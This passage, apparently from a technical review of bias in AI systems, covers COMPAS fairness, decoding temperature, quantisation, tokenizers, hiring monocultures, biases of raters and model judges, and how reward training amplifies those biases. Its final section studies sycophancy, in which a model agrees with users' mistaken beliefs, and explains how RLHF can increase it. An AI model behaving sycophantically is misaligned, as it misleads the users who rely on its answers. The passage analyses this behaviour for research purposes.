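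The base rates do not explain the whole gap, however. If COMPAS had flagged 72% of white reoffenders too, with the same predictive value, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 32% according to the equation, and the gap would have been about 13 points instead of 21. COMPAS also failed Northpointe's own criterion when ProPublica compared the sexes, because 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended, against 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

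The choice of which criterion to prioritize depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives every flagged defendant the same extra penalty. If that penalty is 60 days in jail, a 21-point gap in false positive rates means that Black defendants who would not reoffend spend about 13 more days in jail on average than their white counterparts. The main objection to closing the gap is that it would generally require a different threshold for each race, so a judge would treat two defendants with the same estimated risk differently.

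The threshold also depends on how much worse it is to miss a reoffender than to flag someone wrongly. If a miss is *k* times as bad, the total harm is lowest when the court flags everyone whose risk exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). Chouldechova cites estimates of *k* from 2.6 to more than 15, which would put the threshold anywhere from 28% down to about 6%. Whoever sets the threshold has to judge how to weigh these harms, because more accurate data can't settle that question.

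### Turning probabilities into words

The sampling temperature, *T*, is the main setting for choosing words from a language model's probabilities, and it controls how random the choice is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40% in a sentence about a doctor, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "he" to about 69%.

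| Temperature | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69% | 31% |
| 0 (always the likeliest word) | 100% | 0% |

If a model only slightly favours "he" when writing about a doctor, a thousand such sentences generated at temperature 0 would all be about a male doctor. Any later model trained on those sentences would have this exaggeration in its training data.

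Researchers first measured this kind of amplification in image labelling. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a program to label photographs with an activity and the person doing it. The program chose the highest-scoring combination of labels, much as a language model at temperature 0 picks the most likely word. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but when the program labelled new photographs as cooking, it labelled the cook as a man only 16% of the time.

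Zhao and colleagues measured amplification as the increase in the favoured sex's share, averaged over activities, and found an increase of 5.0 percentage points. In a second collection, which paired people with objects, it was 3.6 points. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. They then kept the trained model and changed only the labelling step, aiming to hold each activity's balance of men and women within 5 points of the training data. This cut the average amplification for activities by 40.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

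Tests of language models give mixed results on whether a higher temperature reduces bias. In *LLMs on Trial*, simulated judges were noticeably less biased at temperature 1 than at 0. In *B-score* (2025), GPT-4o always picked the same digit at temperature 0. At 1.5 it still picked 7 about 40% of the time, four times as often as a fair draw would. *SPAGBias* (2026), which tested whether models associate places with men or women, found that temperature had little effect on most models. *DIF* (2025) found no clear pattern, and in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) no single temperature minimised bias in every model.

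Some of this disagreement may come from what the tests count as bias. A higher temperature shifts probability from the most likely answer to the others. This reduces measured bias if the most likely answer is a stereotype, but increases it if that answer is a refusal to stereotype. That could explain why, in *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), average agreement with biased statements about Nepali society rose from 0.36 at temperature 0 to 0.43 at temperature 1.

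In *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), Che, Haque and colleagues had models write stories about people in 60 occupations. In Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model that writes from left to right, always choosing the most likely word raised the share of female main characters only from 78.6% to 81.7%. This overall figure could hide larger shifts in opposite directions in different occupations.

Decoding mattered much more in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, in any order. By default, one such model, LLaDA, generates a candidate word for every blank and keeps the candidates with the highest probabilities. A candidate "she" is therefore less likely to be kept than a candidate "he" if the model gives "he" a higher probability. Che and colleagues estimate that this would lower an option's probability from 40% to 22%.

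LLaDA's rule also tends to fill in words that suit a male character before it reaches the first pronoun. In one set of stories, the model gave a 66% probability that a manager was a woman, but only 21% of the managers it wrote about were women. Filling in more words at once saves time but made the problem worse. On prompts where the model didn't strongly favor either gender, the share of male characters rose from 55% with one word per step to 80% with four.

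To correct this, the researchers first draw the pronoun from the model's probabilities, then fill in the rest. This takes one extra run of the model. The method preserves any stereotype in those probabilities, but a developer can instead set an even split between "he" and "she".

### Compressing a model

Developers often compress a trained model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantisation stores each weight (a number the model learned) with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Pruning removes some weights. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, and if these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, rounding changes a weight by up to 0.07. Compression rarely changes an answer that scores well above the alternatives, but it can change one that scores only slightly higher. These narrow margins are more likely in rare cases because the model was trained on few examples of them.

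Early evidence on compression came from image models. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that heavily compressed networks matched the originals in overall accuracy but behaved very differently on a small subset of images. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) found that pruning disproportionately harmed performance on under-represented features.

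The results for language models are less consistent. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, compressed four models in several ways. Storing weights in 8 bits usually changed little, while stronger compression tended to increase stereotyping in the models' answers. On questions that gave too little information to answer, one method of 3-bit compression raised Llama 3.1 8B's bias score from 3.8 to 13.0 but did not change Qwen2.5-14B's score. The 3-bit Llama also became much less capable, with its accuracy on a general knowledge exam falling from 63.1% to 42.6%. Most differences between demographic groups stayed about the same.

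Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. If compression makes 100 answers biased and another 100 unbiased, the average stays the same. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) examined 50 compressed versions of ten models and found no overall tendency towards more or less bias. But even where average scores did not change significantly, 13–14% of answers changed on two multiple-choice tests and 21% changed on a test of conversations. The original model's uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as its confident ones.

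Compression reduced bias against some groups and increased it against others. In one 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B, the rate of biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 points, while in a 4-bit version of a much smaller Qwen model, the rate for men rose by 18.6 points. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Hua and colleagues recommend testing each group separately after compression and using 8 bits where possible, because 4-bit versions changed their behaviour four to six times as often as 8-bit ones.

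### Splitting languages into tokens

Before pretraining, developers fix the list of tokens that a language model can read and write. A common method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the list is full. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in a rarer language stay split into several tokens.

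Companies usually charge by the token, so if a language needs three times as many tokens as English for the same content, each request costs three times as much. The extra tokens also use up the context window, the limited number of tokens a model can handle at once. A window of 120,000 tokens holds only as much content in that language as 40,000 tokens hold in English.

*Tokka-Bench* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same content. Token lists have grown from about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 (2019) to about 200,000 in OpenAI's gpt-oss and 262,000 in Google's Gemma 3 (both 2025). Larger lists leave more room for languages other than English, so newer models may have smaller gaps.

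Developers can also give poorly served languages more of the tokenizer's vocabulary. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) reports that an earlier experiment with this approach reduced the number of tokens per word in such languages by 15–30%. English need not require more tokens as a result. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) cites a new tokenizer design for 204 languages that needs fewer tokens than GPT-4o's, even for English. However, *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that token counts alone are an unreliable guide to how well a model performs.

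### Many employers using one model

If many employers use the same screening model, one mistake by the model may lead all of them to reject a qualified applicant. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of 1,000 qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, about 0.2³ = 0.8% of the applicants, or 8 people, will be rejected by all three. If they use the same model and the same data about each applicant, all three will reject the same 200 people. Both cases have 600 wrong rejections in total.

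*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied this with data from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants using online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database. It reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor session could affect many applications.

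Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If rejections at that rate had been independent across positions, about 3% and 0.02% of these applicants, respectively, would have received no recommendation. The study's own estimate of the rate expected by chance, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also below the observed rate for every number of applications.

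Some of the excess may reflect real differences between applicants, since a weak candidate would do badly with any employer. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They point to an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found no more repeated rejection than chance would produce. But those researchers had made the applications about equally appealing, so no invented applicant was weak everywhere, and the comparison can't show that using a single vendor caused the excess.

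In a simulation, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52. When the simulation limited people to positions linked to their own by shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to have a less than 0.1% chance of being rejected everywhere. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

The study also found racial gaps that pooling the data had hidden. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. When the researchers checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below that level for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. These positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial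 Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains that pooling can hide such gaps if, for example, a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. A low ratio can justify an investigation but does not prove illegal discrimination.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared model need not leave more people without work. If three firms each hire the best remaining person from the same ranking, they hire the top three. With different rankings they would also hire three people, but possibly different ones. The argument holds when firms keep moving down the list until they fill their jobs, but applicants below a fixed threshold may never reach a human recruiter. Even if total employment stays the same, a shared model can concentrate rejection on the same people. Employers could reduce this by having staff review a random sample of applicants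 the model rejected.

### What a test set can hide

An unrepresentative test set can hide the harm from any of these choices. Suppose compression raises the error rate for group B from 10% to 30% and leaves group A's at 5%. If half of the test set comes from group B, the overall error rate rises from 7.5% to 17.5%. If only 2% comes from group B, it rises from 5.1% to 5.5%, and a developer may conclude that compression did almost no harm. A developer who tests only in English can't see the extra tokens that other languages need, and one who has only one employer's records can't see that other employers rejected the same people.

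A test set can also have the wrong mix of outcomes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the news site's main dataset contained too many reoffenders, 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The mistake barely affected the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, but it raised the predictive value. For a score with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%, the predictive value would be 66% in the flawed dataset and 57% in the corrected one.

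Developers also need to test the version of the model that people will use. On one test of conversations, Hua and colleagues found that 4-bit compression moved Qwen2.5-3B from fifth least biased to least biased among the models ranked. A developer who chose the least biased model before compressing it could therefore have picked the wrong one. Their tests used only English and no random sampling, so they don't show how a compressed model would behave in Hindi or at a higher temperature.

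## What human raters' preferences record

The people who give feedback on a language model's answers are another source of bias. Suppose a user writes that their manager keeps interrupting them in meetings and asks what to do. The model writes two answers, one listing three tactics and the other offering sympathy before suggesting a private talk. A rater consults the developer's guidelines and records which one seems better. The developer then merges several raters' choices into one preference label.

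Each step can distort the label. The developer chooses the prompts, so the labels record little about situations the prompts leave out. The rater can choose only between the answers the model wrote. If both advise confronting the manager, a rater who thinks junior staff should never do so cannot record that view. This limit may be common. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 21 leading models varied much less in their preferences than 15,000 people in five countries.

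Developers usually ask raters to choose the more "helpful" answer, which one rater may take to mean informative and another comforting. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that OpenAI's 2022 instructions called for helpful, truthful and harmless answers without specifying whose standard to apply. Raters could follow company policy, their own views or the community's. Developers also compare raters' answers with one another's or with the developers' own, and both checks can remove raters who disagree for good reasons.

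### Who the raters are

Developers publish little about their raters. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) notes that outsiders have limited information about who labels most of the data behind reward models. In the older field of hate-speech detection, *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) found that more than half of the datasets it surveyed did not report raters' demographics.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling of all kinds. Most labelling tasks require a desktop computer, which shuts out the roughly 60% of potential workers in emerging economies who have only a smartphone. Workers who fear losing their pay guess what the client wants instead of giving their own view, which can make raters seem to agree more than they do.

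Groups of raters differ in how they judge the same text. Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotational awareness than white participants did. But people within each group also disagreed, so a rater's group is a weak guide to that person's ratings. Agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

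Age may shape raters' preferences more than race or politics does. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare pairs of chatbots. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplies raters for research and so benefits if rater demographics matter, but they released their data.

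A smaller study, *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), found no significant effect of location, language or experience on people's overall preference for safer answers. It had only 57 participants, too few to rule out moderate differences.

### Dialect and insults

Disagreements about dialect do not always follow racial lines. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), conservative raters scored posts in African American English as more racist than other raters did, but Black and white raters found them about equally offensive. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that Black participants rated general online comments as more offensive than other groups did. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), raters from the dialect's community saw most emotions in tweets more often than outsiders did, but outsiders saw disgust more often in tweets with heavy dialect.

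In *ModelCitizens* (2025), raters from outside the group being discussed rated comments about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but they rated comments about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. No single correction would fix these differences, because their direction depends on the group.

If raters mark down a dialect, reward models trained on their choices should also score it lower, but the evidence for this is mixed. Mire and colleagues used rules to convert prompts and answers into African American English, then tested 17 reward models. On the converted text, the models picked the preferred answer 4 percentage points less often on average. All 17 also scored the converted answers lower than the originals.

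Awkward conversion may explain part of that result, since speakers of the dialect rated one set of conversion rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues used text that people had written in both varieties, only 6 of the 17 models preferred the mainstream version. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found unstable preferences. Reward models scored single words specific to the dialect above standard ones, but penalised the dialect in some longer reasoning tasks. Neither study examined the raters, so neither can show that the raters caused the models' preferences.

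One remedy is to have speakers of a dialect label text in that dialect. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) did this for sexist comments in Arabic, with three native speakers per dialect and guidelines that used examples from that dialect. Each group included at least one woman, because a rater's gender can affect judgements of sexism. But if the developer keeps only the majority's label, two men can still outvote the only woman in their group on every comment.

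### What a majority vote removes

Suppose 20% of the raters in a pool always find a certain joke insulting and the other 80% never do. For each answer containing the joke, the developer picks raters from the pool at random and labels the answer insulting if most of those picked say it is.

| Raters per answer | Answers labelled insulting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 11 | 1.2% |

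When 20% of raters hold a different view from the rest, adding more raters to a majority vote makes that view disappear almost completely. Majority voting reduces careless errors in the same way. If every rater makes a random mistake 20% of the time, a vote among eleven reduces the error rate to 1.2%. The votes on a single answer look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the developer has to record who gave each label and check whether the same people dissent across many answers. Reporting the share of votes instead of the winner would preserve the minority's view, but also the mistakes.

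Real disagreements between raters are concentrated on questions that involve values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of disagreements between raters in HateXplain, a widely used hate-speech dataset, were about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Munir and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of toxicity verdicts.

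Keeping every rating instead of only the majority vote may help, but the evidence conflicts. Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced a model's toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Keeping them all also left about three times as many ratings to train on, which could account for some of the benefit. In the HateXplain study, training on the spread of votes or on each rater's labels did not restore accuracy on posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive.

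### Whether an answer is a preference at all

Keeping minority views makes sense only if raters hold the views they record. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should test for this before deciding how to combine ratings. They propose four checks:

- whether a rater scores the same item similarly on another day
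- whether rewording an item changes the score
- whether reversing the order of two answers changes the choice
- whether a rater takes a coherent position across items that involve the same value

They applied the first two checks to existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, people scored how harmful it would be to fulfil various requests, both on scales that ran up to 100. When the same person rated two closely matching items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs examined in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

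In 44 cases in PRISM, a rater scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference, as when one person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater had in mind. These proportions apply only to the conflicting cases, not to preference labels in general.

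The rewording check is harder to interpret. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. But raters on average scored the first wording about 15 points higher, so many may have seen a real difference. Average scores barely differed within the other two pairs.

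People can also have no preference about the quality a developer cares about most. Petrova and colleagues let participants declare a tie, which they did in 10% of comparisons when asked for an overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. A form that required a winner would have recorded those ties as preferences.

### Dropping inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. They also describe a 13.2-point shift in mean ratings, but that figure is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

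The flipped verdicts also lack a baseline. In the simulation that produced them, five raters at a time voted on each prompt. The paper's appendix reports 17 flips when only the more consistent half of the raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Some verdicts on borderline prompts would probably flip whichever half was removed, and the researchers did not test a random half for comparison.

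Dropping less consistent raters can introduce its own bias. In PluriHarms, these raters were more permissive, so removing them makes the verdicts stricter. Consistency alone doesn't show that the stricter verdicts are better.

The consistency measure used for this test adds to the problem. It divides the variance of a rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. Suppose one rater scores every request about drugs 90 and every request about privacy 10, while another scores dangerous requests 90 and harmless ones 10 within both themes. The first rater's ratio is 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. The second's is about 1, which counts as no better than random, even though the second rater may be judging each request more carefully.

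Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographics, politics and personality hardly predicted how inconsistent they were, so dropping inconsistent raters need not exclude a particular group. With about 100 raters, though, they could not rule out small effects. They also left open whether dropping these raters would improve a reward model.

Repeating identical items is a fairer test of a rater. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. A developer could then give less weight to unreliable ratings and check whether this shifts the average verdict or changes which groups have influence. Repetition can't detect raters who consistently interpret "helpful" differently from others, so developers also need to ask raters what the word means to them.

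### Raters under strain

A rater's judgement might also change with working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If so, their labels would partly record their distress.

By their algebra, if a fraction *f* of labels come from strained raters, whose probability of choosing the comforting answer is higher by δ, the overall probability rises by *f*δ. With *f* = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53% to 47% in favor of the comforting answer. Averaging over more labels does not remove this shift, just as it does not remove any other consistent error.

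Shared working conditions would also make the labels less informative. If 1,000 raters work in teams of 200 and judgements within each team have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the shift harder to estimate but does not change its average size.

The algebra is sound, but the values of *f*, δ and the correlation are illustrative. Nobody has shown that strained raters prefer comforting answers. Evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material, and little is known about strain among people who compare chatbot answers. A warm chatbot is weak evidence for the theory because its developer may have made it warm on purpose. The most direct test would track whether raters' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing material, but that would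 require companies' private records.

### Three roles for a rater

Coyne argues that what counts as bias in preference labels depends on why the developer consults raters. Raters may apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers could handle. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how the system behaves. The table applies these roles to the joke that 20% of raters find insulting.

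| Role | Whom to recruit | When the labels are biased | What to do about the 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | They depart from the designers' judgement | Overrule them unless the designers agree |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | They depart from the truth | Find out whether they know something the others miss |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample | They misstate the spread of opinion | Record that 20% object |
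| Authority | A random or representative group | Some people get less than a fair say | Follow a fair procedure, possibly majority rule |

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project fits the first role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The raters didn't need to be representative for that purpose, although the public could still object to the purpose itself. That same year, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. Coyne reads this as treating raters as evidence.

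Whether to drop inconsistent raters also depends on their role. If raters serve as an extension of the designer's judgment, the designer can drop anyone unreliable. If raters have authority, dropping them for inconsistency is like disqualifying voters for changing their minds.

Coyne argues that raters can have real authority even though the developer hires them and writes the questions, since governments also create independent bodies and then keep their distance. But raters would have such authority only if they were chosen randomly or representatively and the developer agreed to be bound by them. A company that claims to follow the public's values while removing raters who disagree with its staff meets neither condition. Coyne warns that such a claim can appear to shift responsibility for the system's behaviour from the company to its raters.

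Coyne recommends separating the questions put to raters and choosing what role the raters should play in each. For example, doctors could judge whether medical advice is accurate, while a representative sample judges whether a joke is acceptable.

### Models as raters

Many developers now have a language model compare the answers, because it is much cheaper than hiring people. In one method, constitutional AI, the designers write principles and a model applies them. Coyne describes this as a mixture of roles, in which the principles extend the designers' judgement and the model supplies evidence from its pretraining about what the principles mean.

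Model raters also have biases, such as position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. A developer can detect it by showing the model each pair of answers in both orders, and can reduce it by counting a win only when the same answer wins both times. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) found that position bias had almost disappeared from the five 2026 language models it tested as judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an average position bias of 0.020 for three Anthropic models and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5.

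Results on length are less consistent. The October study found a bias towards longer answers in all five of its judges from 2026, while *Reliability without Validity* measured a length bias of no more than 0.010 in any of its 21 judges. The second study used only one set of instructions and one measure of length, and it warns against assuming that the bias has gone.

A preference for longer answers is also reasonable when the extra text is useful. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether judges favoured useful content or length itself by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. All five judges usually preferred a complete answer to a shortened one, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o also penalised filler, while the other judges tended to favour longer answers whatever their content. Counting only how often the longer answer wins would therefore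 misclassify some good judgement as bias.

Self-preference is harder to measure because a judge's own answers may be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this problem. It also affects the finding in *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) that models judging answers about images tend to score their own outputs higher. For example, if a model picks its own answers 60% of the time and independent experts pick them 55% of the time, only the 5-point excess suggests self-preference, and even that depends on the experts being right.

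Human reviewers may catch fewer errors than expected. Munir and colleagues report that people who review a model's labels tend to confirm plausible ones instead of doing the work needed to disagree. Adding more model judges may not help either if they make the same mistakes.

Tests for whether a model can replace human raters can also favor the majority's view. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of raters, *AltRA-Test* (2026) found that a model following the larger group usually passed such a test, while one following the smaller group rarely did. The paper recommends separate versions of the test when the model is meant to represent each group's perspective. It also advises against using the test when agreement among human raters is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement falls below 0.1.

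## How reward training enlarges a bias in the ratings

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and a language model can either agree or correct the user. Raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, perhaps because it sounds more supportive. Training on their choices can produce a model that agrees 88% of the time.

### From ratings to a trained model

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry rule, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred:

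P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*r*<sub>B</sub>))

Here *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and exp(*r*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *r*. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 0.20 gives 1/(1 + exp(−0.20)), or 55%. A reward model that fits the ratings perfectly therefore scores the agreeing answer 0.20 higher. At this point it has copied the raters' bias without enlarging it.

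The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the ideal result of this training:

π(*y*|*x*) = π<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

In this formula, *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the answer's reward. The starting model gives that answer with probability π<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*), and the trained model gives it with probability π(*y*|*x*). *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities of all answers sum to one. β sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model.

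If the starting model is equally likely to agree or correct, the trained model's odds of agreeing are exp(0.20/β) to 1. With β = 1, the odds are 1.22 to 1, so the model agrees 55% of the time, which matches the ratings. With β = 0.1, the odds are 7.4 to 1, and it agrees 88% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model would give an answer, depending on the share of raters who prefer it.

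| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 60% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

This amplifies the bias in the sense that the model gives the answer more often than raters preferred it. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, this happens whenever β is below 1. That threshold depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

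The same step also enlarges good judgement. If 55% of raters chose the correct answer, a model trained with β = 0.1 would give that answer 88% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues see this as a purpose of preference training. They want a model to learn about a misconception that half of people hold, but not to state it as fact in half of its answers. Raising β is therefore a poor way to correct for biased ratings, because it also weakens the effect of sound ones.

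Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs of answers, a method Rafailov and colleagues call direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rearranging the second formula gives *r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln(π(*y*|*x*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*)) + β ln *Z*(*x*). The Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the *Z* terms cancel. The rule can then predict raters' choices from the language model's probabilities, and DPO adjusts those probabilities until the predictions fit the ratings.

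In the example with β = 0.1, the predictions fit when the model agrees 88% of the time, because 0.1 × ln(88/12) is 0.20. Skipping the reward model therefore does not remove the amplification. Both methods have the same ideal solution, but real training uses limited data and may stop before reaching it, so the model's actual rate may differ from this 88% limit.

### When sycophancy grows

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. A real prompt has many possible agreeing and correcting answers, each with its own reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on these rewards makes agreement more common. Let *p* be the starting model's probability of agreeing. Let *M*<sub>1</sub> be the average of exp(*r*/β) over its agreeing answers and *M*<sub>0</sub> the same average over its correcting answers. Then:

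change in the probability of agreeing = *p*(1 − *p*)(*M*<sub>1</sub> − *M*<sub>0</sub>)/*Z*

Sycophancy on a prompt grows exactly when *M*<sub>1</sub> is larger than *M*<sub>0</sub>. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) keeps the increase small for models that already answer correctly almost every time. In the example with β = 0.1, a model that starts by agreeing 10% of the time ends at 45%, but one that starts at 1% ends at 7%. (A smaller β means stronger training here; Shapira and colleagues define it the other way round.)

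When β is large, the condition is met if agreeing answers have the higher average reward, but when β is small, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 5. The average reward is then 1 for agreeing answers and 0.5 for corrections. If the model initially agrees half the time, training with β = 10 raises agreement slightly, to 51%. Training with β = 1 lowers it to 15%, because it strongly favours the corrections with a reward of 5. A few flattering answers with very high rewards could instead raise agreement.

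To trace the reward gap back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues use only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each pair, they calculate the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, which is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 in the example, and average these values over all the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry rule describes the raters exactly, this average equals the gap in mean reward.

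Agreeing answers could win most comparisons with corrections yet have a lower average reward, so counting wins could give the wrong sign for the difference in reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so dangerous that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so corrections have the higher average reward.

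Shapira and colleagues then tested reward models on factual questions. Some prompts included a wrong guess, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and others asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

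Next, the researchers had a different language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer became more sycophantic on prompts where the rewards favoured agreement, and less so on the others. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

The prediction held in both directions, but the agreeing and correcting answers were generated from different instructions, so the reward models may have responded to an encouraging tone as well as to agreement. The researchers also did not measure whether the raters behind these reward models favored agreement. For that, they rely on their mathematics and on a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

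Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is β ln(*M*<sub>1</sub>/*M*<sub>0</sub>), or zero if *M*<sub>1</sub> is no larger than *M*<sub>0</sub>. In the opening example, the penalty is 0.20, which cancels the raters' bias and leaves the model at 50%. They proved that this correction changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible, but they did not test it.

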